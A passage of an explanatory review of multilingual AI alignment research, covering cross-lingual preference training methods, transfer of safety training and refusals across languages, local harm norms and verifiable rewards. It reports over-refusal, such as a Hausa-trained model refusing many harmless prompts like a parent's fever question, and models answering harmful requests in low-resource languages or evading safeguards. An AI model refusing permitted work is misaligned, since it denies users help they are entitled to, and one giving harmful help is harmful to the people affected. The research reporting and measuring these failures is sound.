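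The score depends on how much training changed an answer's probability, not on how likely the answer is. An answer with a log-probability of −30 under both models would be by far the most likely of the three, but it would score 0. This helps across languages because the ratio largely cancels the low probability that both models may give Swahili text when they were trained on little of it. But if neither model handles Swahili well, the remaining score may be mostly noise.

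*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) applied the idea in English, using a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to label the model's own new answers for another round of DPO. But *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward was consistently worse at evaluating answers than a separately trained reward model, in English-language tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The paper leaves other languages to future work.

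### Scoring answers against English prompts

In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended this to other languages. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B trained with SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 English preference pairs labelled by an AI model rather than directly by people.

The method works in rounds:

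1. Google Translate turns 3,000 English prompts into each target language.
2. The current model writes ten answers to each translated prompt.
3. The implicit reward scores each answer, but with the English prompt in place of the translated one. A sentence in front of the prompt asks for an answer only in the target language.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, attached to the translated prompt.
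5. DPO trains the model on the pairs from all the languages, with an extra term that raises the probability of the chosen answers.

For the parent's question about fever, the model would write ten answers in Swahili. The scoring step would then measure how much DPO had raised the probability of each Swahili answer as a reply to the English question "What should I do if my child has a fever at night?" The score also includes a length penalty, tuned separately for each language so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average.

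The English prompt matters because the model learned its preferences from English prompts. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of scoring on 100 pairs per language, with GPT-4o as the judge. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the answer's language | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
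| Implicit reward, answer translated into English | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Separate reward model | 65 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

The separate reward model was trained on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Averaged over the four languages other than English, it agreed with GPT-4o 62% of the time, while the new method agreed with GPT-4o 65% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Translating the answers first gave results no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suspect that the language model used for translation distorted the answers.

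An agreement of 65% is modest, especially since the method pairs the best and worst of ten answers, which should be easier to tell apart than two random ones. It was still enough to improve the policy. The next table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over English and the four other languages. The length-controlled win rate is adjusted statistically to remove the effect of answer length.

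| | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.71 | 12.27 | 1,695 |
| After one round | 21.86 | 16.52 | 2,024 |
| After two rounds | 26.43 | 18.24 | 2,255 |

After two rounds, the win rate had risen by 12.72 percentage points and the length-controlled win rate by 5.97. More than half of the raw gain disappears after controlling for length, and answers grew by a third despite the length penalty. English accounts for little of the average improvement, since the gains without it are 12.4 and 6.5 points.

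The scoring method also mattered in training. After one round with English prompts, length-controlled win rates rose by 3.2 to 5.5 points in every language. With prompts in the answer's own language, the gain was about 4 points in French but close to zero in German. Scoring translated answers made the policy worse in every language except English.

For a separate experiment with Bengali, Thai and Swahili, Yang and colleagues report only raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Over two rounds, these rose from 4.35% to 14.09% in Bengali and from 14.17% to 29.55% in Thai, but only from 3.43% to 6.28% in Swahili. A likely reason for Swahili's weak result is that the method can choose only among the model's own answers, which in Swahili may all be poor.

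### CroCo: an English reward model and the model's own answers

*CroCo* also trains a policy on its own answers, but scores them with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has a multilingual base and was trained on English preferences. The Copenhagen team used 20,000 English prompts and their translations into six European languages, and paired the best sampled answer to each prompt with a weaker one.

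The team argues that the reward model needs only to rank answers correctly within each language, since an offset in a language's scores cancels when both answers are in that language. But when the model trains on all languages together, the two answers in a pair can be in different languages, and an offset could then determine which one is preferred. The team found that average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within a language. This is reassuring for the seven European languages tested, but the differences might be larger for Hindi or Arabic, where other reward models have given unusually high scores.

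Mixed pairs can also teach the policy to prefer answers in the wrong language. This happened when the team used a prompt in the language of the rejected answer, rather than that of the chosen answer as in the main version. EuroLLM's average score then fell below its starting point in six of the seven languages. In Italian, it rose by 7.3 points, which the team attributes to having few, noisy Italian tests.

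CroCo barely improved scores on tests of knowledge and comprehension, but it had a clearer effect on open-ended answers. The team gave EuroLLM-9B and a smaller model, Tiny Aya, 498 prompts per language before and after training, and two AI judges compared the answers. Ties counted as half a win, so a 50% win rate means the judges favored neither version overall.

| Length-controlled win rate against the starting model, average of seven languages (%) | Judge: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Judge: Magistral Small |
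|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Tiny Aya, 3 billion parameters | 61.0 | 51.8 |

For Tiny Aya, most of the improvement depends on which judge we believe. Magistral preferred the untrained model's answers in English and Danish. The reward model is built on a Qwen model and the more favorable judge is also from the Qwen family, so they may favor similar answers. However, Magistral is less accurate than the Qwen judge on M-RewardBench (78.9% versus 90.8%), and a less accurate judge tends to give win rates closer to 50%.

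The team also trained EuroLLM separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have much less digital text, and the model's answers improved in all four. All the languages in the study are European and use the Latin alphabet. The team lists the lack of human evaluation among its limitations.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on translated example answers did much worse, lowering EuroLLM's scores on the knowledge and comprehension tests by 3.8 to 9.9 points across the seven languages. The team thinks this is because SFT copies errors in the translations, whereas a comparison can still be informative when both answers are flawed. But DPO used the model's own answers and translated only the prompts, so the source of the answers may matter as much as the training method.

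*CroCo* reports that the Llama model from Yang and colleagues scored 3.6 to 10.0 points below EuroLLM in four languages. The two methods started from different base models, so this is not a fair comparison of them.

### Ranking English and translated answers together

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, proposed Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), which keeps the English answers in the training data as a guide. It needs English preference pairs with labels, and a good translator:

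1. GPT-5 translates 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into the target language, including the prompt and both answers.
2. Each translated prompt now has four answers: the chosen and rejected ones in both languages. CRPO ranks them in a fixed order: chosen in the target language, chosen in English, rejected in the target language, rejected in English.
3. The answers receive values of 9, 7, 5 and 4 in that order.
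4. Training raises the implicit reward of higher-ranked answers above that of lower-ranked ones, for all six possible pairs. An additional SFT term trains the model to produce the chosen answer in the target language.

The loss for each pair is w · log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)), where s_i and s_j are the implicit rewards of the higher- and lower-ranked answers. Without the weight w, this is the DPO loss. The weight is the difference between the two answers' values multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the answers get further apart in the model's current ranking. With base-2 logarithms, the factor is about 0.37 for neighbors and 0.13 for answers two places apart.

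Lee and colleagues chose the values so that quality would count for more than language. The chosen and rejected answers in the target language differ by 4, while the chosen answers in the two languages differ by only 2. But the distance factor can reverse this. Once the model ranks all four answers as intended, the chosen answers in the two languages are adjacent, so their weight is 2 × 0.37 = 0.74. The chosen and rejected answers in the target language are two places apart, so their weight is only 4 × 0.13 = 0.52. If they were adjacent, it would be 1.48.

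Lee and colleagues trained three base models in each of five languages and compared CRPO with ordinary DPO on the same English and translated preference pairs. GPT-5 judged the trained models' answers to 805 translated questions against those of a model trained only with SFT. A win rate below 50% means that preference training made the answers worse.

| Length-controlled win rate against the SFT model (%) | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
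|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 57.8 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, CRPO | 64.2 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CRPO | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B, CRPO | 62.8 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 |

CRPO beat ordinary DPO in all 15 comparisons. With every base model, DPO on preference pairs translated from English made Swahili and Bengali answers worse than they were before DPO.

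CRPO produced a clear improvement only for Llama 3 in Swahili. Llama 3 barely improved in Bengali, Mistral stayed about the same in Swahili, and Llama 2 got worse in both languages. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Llama 2 scored 25% after CRPO, the same as guessing, while Llama 3 scored 37%. Preferences seem to transfer only if the base model already understands some of the language.

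The ranking also assumes that users prefer a good English answer to a bad one in their own language. Lee and colleagues worried that the opposite order would teach the model to match the language and neglect quality. When they tested that order with Llama 3, results were slightly worse in Chinese, Korean and Indonesian and about the same in Bengali. In Swahili, the length-controlled win rate rose from 61.9% to 67.4%. The opposite order may also suit users who can't read English.

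GPT-5 preferred the CRPO model's English answers to the SFT model's in every combination of base model and target language, though sometimes only narrowly.

### A starting point that adapts to 100 examples

The method in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* does need labels in the target language, but only about 100. It treats each language as a separate task and looks for model parameters from which training in a new language makes fast progress:

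1. Draw some preference pairs from several source languages.
2. For each language, take a trial training step from the current starting point.
3. Measure the loss after that step, using fresh pairs from the same language.
4. Adjust the starting point to reduce this loss, averaged over the languages, and repeat.
5. Train from the final starting point on 100 pairs in the target language.

The method minimizes the average over languages of L(ω − α∇L(ω)), where ω is the starting point, L is a language's preference loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the size of the trial step. Ordinary joint training minimizes the average of L(ω).

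An invented example with one parameter shows how joint training and meta-learning differ. Language A has the loss ½ω², which is lowest at 0, and language B has 2(ω − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Joint training settles at 0.8, close to B's optimum, because the same error adds more loss in B. With a learning rate of α = 0.2, one training step removes 80% of the distance to B's optimum but only 20% of the distance to A's. Meta-learning therefore gives a starting point of 0.2, close to A's optimum. After one step in each language separately, the total loss is 0.06 when starting from 0.2 and 0.21 when starting from 0.8.

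The researchers applied this to the policy with DPO, and separately to a reward model, which they then used to train a policy with GRPO. They tested Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters and BLOOM with 7.1 billion. Each model in the table adapted to 100 pairs in the target language, and the win rates compare it with the same model before any training.

| Win rate (%) | Meta-learning first | Joint training first | Target language only |
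|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Indonesian, reward model and GRPO | 82.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3, Indonesian, DPO | 76.9 | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 3, Slovak, reward model and GRPO | 77.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| BLOOM, French, DPO | 59.9 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| BLOOM, Romanian, DPO | 62.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |

The headline improvement of "up to 33.4%" is the difference in percentage points between 82.1% and 48.7% in the first row. This was the best result, for one language with the smaller model. On BLOOM, meta-learning gained about 5 to 8 points over training on the target language alone, and only 1 to 5 points over joint training. With 40,000 target-language pairs instead of 100, joint training did better than meta-learning on BLOOM in all three languages tested.

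The choice of source languages mattered little. When French was the target, meta-training on Romance languages worked about as well as meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese and three Indian languages.

English was not among the source languages in these experiments, but English preferences may have entered through the data. Most of the pairs came from Okapi, where ChatGPT ranked answers after translating them into English. The judge was a reward model trained on the full preference dataset, so it could give the policy higher scores for repeating any systematic error in ChatGPT's rankings.

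A high win rate can also mean little when the starting model is very weak. Before meta-learning, Gemma answered a Romanian request for three marketing strategies in English, mostly with questions and generic advice. After meta-learning, it replied mainly in Romanian, but the researchers note malformed phrases and repetition. Even so, its length-controlled win rate in Romanian was 79%.

### When is a good English answer good in another language?

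The methods rely on English preferences at different points.

| Method | What it needs besides prompts | Where English preferences enter | Judge of the written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | A DPO-trained model and its reference model | Scores for answers in the target language | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| CroCo | A reward model trained on English preferences | Scores for answers in the target language | Qwen3.6, Magistral |
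| CRPO | Labelled English pairs and a translator | Labels copied to translated answers | GPT-5 |
| Meta-learning | Labelled pairs in several languages, plus about 100 in the target language | Okapi's rankings of English translations | A reward model trained on the same dataset |

All four assume that a good answer in English is also good in the target language. This is plausible for much of the fever advice. A parent in any country needs to know how to check the child's temperature, how much medicine is safe for the child's weight and which symptoms call for a doctor. In both Swahili and English, an answer that covers these points in a sensible order should be better than a vague one.

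The assumption is much weaker for politeness. English preference pairs can't teach a model when to use *du* or *Sie*. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding leaves German replies intact, so it could in principle score the two forms differently. But it also replaces the German prompt with an English one, which removes any sign of how formally the user wrote. CRPO is more exposed because it copies the label, so if a translator spoils the better answer, as in the message to Ms Weber, CRPO still ranks it first.

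Preference transfer can also fail on local facts. English preference data might favor an answer that tells a parent to call a nurse helpline, which is good advice only where one exists. Norms about what an assistant should discuss may also differ. *Pak3H* (2026), which introduces an Urdu benchmark, objects that studies of preference transfer report aggregate gains and do not test whether the results fit culturally distinct, low-resource settings.

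Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work, and Lee and colleagues warn that their translated tests may miss cultural context. The meta-learning researchers say their method could carry biases and safety standards from high-resource languages into other languages.

Meta-learning is the only one of the four methods designed to correct such errors, because its last step uses preferences from the target language. The 100 pairs used in that step would need to come from speakers of the language, but in the experiments they did not. By the earlier estimate for Swahili labels, 100 pairs would cost between $700 and $2,250. A second set of 100 pairs could test any of the four methods, but it would measure agreement with Swahili speakers only to within about ten percentage points.

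## Does safety training carry over between languages, and does it fit local norms?

Safety training in English makes models safer in many other languages, but much less reliably in languages with little digital text. OpenAI and Meta tested the safety of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-Chat mostly in English, so people who use these models in other languages depend on the safety training carrying over.

Safety training can carry over to a new language without fitting the norms of the people who speak it, because the model still applies the standards it learned. For example, it might refuse harmful requests in fluent Hausa but miss an insult that any Hausa speaker would recognize.

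### English-only training against toxic text

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English preference pairs, each containing a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They then gave the models prompts meant to provoke toxic text in 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Russian. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity.

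The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the 17 languages.

| Model | Before English DPO (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The two smallest models improved most, probably because Li and colleagues updated all the parameters in those models but less than 2% of the parameters in the larger ones. Training also made the models' text harder for a separate language model to predict, which suggests that it was less fluent, and made the larger models' continuations less varied.

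To find out why English pairs worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT, whose layers contain 196,608 neurons. A neuron becomes active when the preceding text fits a certain pattern, and then makes certain words more likely to come next. Using a toxicity detector trained on English comments, the team found 36 neurons that promoted toxic words and were active on the English prompts. Some promoted words with related meanings in several languages at once.

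Turning down these 36 neurons, without any training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. After DPO, the same neurons were less active in every language. English training had apparently suppressed features that the languages share.

If so, transfer should be weaker in languages that mGPT represents differently from English. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how well they could match sentences to their English translations using only mGPT's internal representations. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching worked better, with a correlation of 0.73. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and mGPT was also trained on less text in these four than in the other 13.

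Perspective API doesn't cover low-resource languages, so the study can't show what happens in languages such as Swahili. It also tested how models continue a text, not how they respond to a request. A model can avoid toxic text largely by avoiding certain words, but a harmful request may be polite, so refusing it requires working out what the user wants. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found only limited transfer for refusing such requests.

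### Refusals in low-resource languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested how often three chat models from 2024 refused harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Swahili. Gemma's rate fell from 94.5% in the high-resource languages to 70.3% in the low-resource ones, and Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

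A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have recognized the harm, or it may have recognized it without refusing. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues compared each model's average internal state on harmful and harmless requests in high-resource languages, then used the difference to score the harmfulness of any request. In low-resource languages, the score separated harmful requests from harmless ones far better than chance, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models usually refuse.

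This fits Li and colleagues' finding that languages share internal features. It also resembles the offsets between languages in reward models' scores.

The shift suggests a repair that needs little data. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language to adjust a small classifier, which strengthened the harmfulness signal when it classified a request as harmful and weakened it otherwise. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points in the unmodified models to 54.5. The models still answered some harmful requests even with a stronger signal.

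Government testers found a smaller gap in a different set of languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. People judged whether each response was safe and relevant. In every language, the share of acceptable responses was within about 10–15% of the English result. Both models protected private information better in some other languages than in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on some kinds of harm. Safeguards against deliberate circumvention were the weakest, especially outside English.

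The best recent models have nearly closed the safety gap between languages, even in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used harmful and harmless requests based on situations in particular African countries. Each request was tested in English and in one of ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the responses from 0 to 100.

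| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

OpenAI made both the judge and the highest-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score slightly. The small open models, which are the cheapest to run, were far less safe in African languages than in English. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, also reports that refusals consistently weaken when the same harmful prompts are not in English.

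### Refusals that are only broken text

The language-quality scores matter because a model that writes poor Hausa may seem safe when its answers are merely unusable. Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for responses that give no harmful help only because they are garbled, incomplete or off topic, and they found it often in African languages.

A high refusal rate can be misleading. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B refused all 500 harmful prompts it was given in Hausa. But Gemini, which judged the responses, rated the language of 96.2% of them as low quality. On harmless prompts, the model scored only 25.6% for helpfulness.

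Aziz and colleagues had found that the same model refused only 28.8% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. They used different prompts and didn't test Hausa, but differences in scoring probably explain much of the contrast. Lemofouet and colleagues apparently counted every safe response as a refusal, including broken text, while Aziz and colleagues asked their judge whether the model had refused.

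Lemofouet and colleagues then trained the model on English safety preferences that they had machine-translated into Hausa. People corrected 3,000 of the translated examples and left another 7,000 unchanged. All the trained versions kept the perfect refusal rate, so the table shows the other measures.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (%) | Language quality of refusals (%) |
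|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, corrected examples only | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, all examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected examples only | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT then DPO, all examples | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

SFT made refusals more fluent, but the model also began to refuse many harmless prompts. For example, it might have refused to answer a Hausa-speaking parent's question about a child's fever. DPO removed most of these mistaken refusals, but also most of the added fluency. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. However, the DPO versions score close to the untrained model on every measure, so DPO may just have undone most of what SFT taught.

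AI judges are another source of error. In the joint government exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the judge accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

### Global and local harm

A model can refuse reliably and still apply the wrong standard. To study this, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) separates global harm, which people recognize across the world, such as encouraging suicide, from local harm, which takes some knowledge of a culture or its history to understand. One Filipino prompt is a question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom the education system has left out, so the question is more hostile than an outsider might realize.

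Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts, translated them into English and labelled each as global or local. They marked 34% as local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The annotators chose what to write about, so these differences may reflect their interests as much as their cultures.

Aakanksha and colleagues turned some of the prompts into preference data for six of the languages (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic):

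1. They took 100 prompts in each language, half global and half local, and used Command R+ to write variations on them.
2. Command R+ and a 35-billion-parameter Aya 23 model answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.
3. The team mixed the resulting 5,457 safety pairs with 30,000 general-purpose pairs, so that safety made up about 15% of the data.

They used this mixture to train an early version of Aya 23 8B, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. On the English prompts and their translations, harmful responses fell by 54.7%. In a separate test of general quality, the trained model's answers beat the original's 71% of the time. SFT alone reduced harm slightly more, by 56.6%, but had a lower win rate of 67.4%. DPO therefore improved general quality but not safety. The original model remained better at translation.

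On the prompts that native speakers wrote, harmful responses fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where local harm increased. The team could not explain the French result. All six languages were in the training data, so these figures don't show how well the training would transfer to a new language.

Aakanksha and colleagues also trained models on only one kind of harm. The table shows the reductions after SFT and DPO.

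| Safety prompts in the training data | Reduction in local harm (%) | Reduction in global harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| Local only | 71.1 | 77.8 |
| Both | 59.7 | 64.3 |

Training on local prompts worked best against both kinds of harm. If this holds, developers could spend their annotation budget on local knowledge without losing general safety. But the advantage was much smaller with SFT alone, where training on both kinds of prompts did slightly better against local harm, so the result needs to be replicated.

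GPT-4 judged the responses in all these tests. When native speakers checked a sample, they rated about twice as many responses harmful as GPT-4 did. For the original model, they rated 56.7% harmful and GPT-4 rated 30.8% harmful. For the trained model, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. By the human ratings, training still reduced the share of harmful responses by about 46%. But GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so the model had little chance to learn about harms that GPT-4 overlooked.

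Choosing categories of harm also involves a judgement about local norms. Lemofouet and colleagues dropped copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse from their Hausa data because they considered them irrelevant or unimportant in the local context. Some Hausa speakers would surely disagree, at least about privacy.

The wording of a refusal can fit one culture better than another. Vij and colleagues report that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite. A reward that favors a plain "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in every language would discourage such responses.

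### Whose English, and whose opinions?

In an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Michael Ryan described two ways in which alignment can fail users around the world. A model may misunderstand a user's wording, or it may understand the question but give an answer biased towards Western values. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) looked for both by comparing published models before and after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The chat models were LLaMA-2-Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters.

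One study tested understanding with transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it. Models had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Before any alignment, the models were right about 5% to 8% of the time, with almost no difference between the three groups. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one version of Mistral improved by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

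Every group gained, but Americans gained most. Nearly all of the gap appeared during SFT, and preference training changed the results much less.

The effect on other languages also depended largely on SFT data. On a question-answering test in nine languages, Tülu and Starling improved in most of them, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English, whereas about 13% of Tülu's was in other languages, even though its developers had aimed for an English assistant. Marchisio and colleagues also found, in experiments with Command R, that a small share of multilingual SFT data can make a large difference.

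Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 opinion survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but LLaMA-2-Chat agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Its agreement with Americans also grew relative to its agreement with Jordanians and Chinese people, but not significantly relative to its agreement with Germans or Australians. The other chat models showed similar trends. Meta did not release the SFT-only version of LLaMA-2-Chat, so we can't tell how much of its shift came from RLHF.

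Training did not transfer the reward model's bias about countries to the Starling chat model. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming different countries. Its ranking of 19 countries closely matched American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The chat model, however, ranked countries much as its Mistral base model did. Ryan and colleagues think this is because such questions did not come up during preference training. A reward model's bias may therefore do little harm until training includes prompts on that subject.

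### Can safety instructions backfire in some languages?

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents living in a facility under an increasingly coercive authority figure. He instructed some agents to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. He then measured "collective pathology" with an index that rises with private thoughts and sexual words and falls with protective words. As more agents received the instruction, the index fell in English but rose in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

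The experiment bears only indirectly on RLHF because Fukui changed the agents' prompts, not their training. The results therefore can't show that a reward learned in English backfires in Japanese. The instruction was also in English in every condition, so the Japanese agents had to apply it to a conversation in another language.

The index itself is open to question. At one late point in the scenario, the Japanese agents refused 74% of the time when all of them had the instruction and 52% when none did, so by this measure the instruction helped. Fukui replies that the Japanese refusals appealed to group harmony and didn't confront anyone about a specific act. That difference is real, but counting keywords is a crude way to decide which response is safer.

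The original Japanese result came from an exploratory study with 15 simulations per condition and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038). When Fukui tested three models, the safety instructions helped in English in all of them, but whether they backfired in Japanese depended on the model. The study is a good reason to test safety instructions in each language, but it is weak evidence that Japanese itself reverses their effect.

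### One language, several sets of norms

Fukui also ran the simulation in 16 languages and compared the results with a measure of how readily people in a country accept unequal power. The correlation was 0.47 and not statistically significant (p = 0.064). A more basic problem is that the measure describes countries, and many languages are spoken in more than one.

Cantonese, for example, has more than 85 million native speakers, most of them in southern China, with large communities in Malaysia and Singapore and others in North America, Europe and Australia. It is an official spoken language in Hong Kong and Macau. For the joint government exercise, the Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. With the same wording but a different standard for judging responses, some prompts meant to test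 malicious use no longer worked as tests.

A preference pair labelled in Hong Kong could therefore be wrong for a Cantonese speaker in Toronto. If the dataset records only the language, a reward model can't learn the difference, so it would learn one standard or an average of several. The same problem affects Hausa, which has speakers in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. It also affects English, as the American, Indian and Nigerian transcripts show.

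A country isn't a perfect guide to local norms either. Nigeria has speakers of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. People who share both a country and a language still disagree, which is why Meta recorded disagreement between annotators in Community Alignment.

The Canadian team concluded that the only practical approach is to choose an audience first and evaluate safety for it. For preference data, this would mean recording where annotators live as well as which language they speak. The model would also need some information about where the user is, since Swahili-speaking parents in Kenya and Tanzania may need to call different emergency numbers.

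## Do rewards for correct answers transfer between languages?

Rewards for correct answers transfer between languages, at least on average. In *GRPO Beyond English*, researchers at Apple trained models on puzzles in one language, and the models got better at the same kinds of puzzles in all the other languages tested. But some models became much worse at tasks outside their training. This kind of training can also push a model to reason in English, whatever language the user writes in.

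### What an automatic check can judge

Suppose the parent asks in Swahili how much medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms, and the label specifies 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the right amount is 180 milligrams. A program can find that number in a Swahili answer as easily as in an English one, so the developer needs neither Swahili annotators nor a reward model that works in Swahili. But the program can't measure whether the answer is clear or reassuring, so a reply of only "180 mg" would earn the full reward.

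Developers now use verifiable rewards widely in post-training, including for Qwen3, mainly in math, coding and logic.

The checks can favor some languages over others. A program that expects "1.5" might reject "1,5", the German way of writing the same number, or fail to read Bengali digits. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this kind of bias.

A developer also needs problems with known answers in each language, and these are scarce outside English. One solution is to generate them from templates. Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, translated templates for 94 kinds of task into 14 languages, and native speakers checked the translations in ten. A program fills in the details, so it can produce almost unlimited problems at any difficulty and write the same problem in every language.

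Templates work less well for specialized knowledge such as medicine or law. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary English texts on a subject. They remove part of a passage, turn the gap into a multiple-choice question, and present some of the evidence in the target language or in a mixture of the two languages. The right option stays the same, so a program can still check the model's answer. But the facts come from English sources, so this method would not teach a model which medicines a Kenyan pharmacy sells.

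### Apple's experiment

Apple used problems from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym to train nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three were pretrained Qwen3 models, and three were the finished Qwen3 versions of the same sizes, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. The others were two Gemma 3 models and SmolLM3.

The team trained each model separately in English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. They also trained each model once on a mixture of all eleven languages.

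Each run lasted 500 GRPO steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems, so a full run covered 32,000 problems and 256,000 answers. Training used no KL penalty. A task became harder once the model got more than 70% of its recent attempts right, and could become easier if it got fewer than 10% right. A model with weak Swahili would therefore practice on easier problems in Swahili than in English.

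The training covered 62 kinds of task, such as solving equations, mazes and small sudokus. Apple then tested the models on new problems of the same kinds, on 30 kinds of task that were not in the training, and on two sets of math problems, MGSM and PolyMath.

### How the reward works

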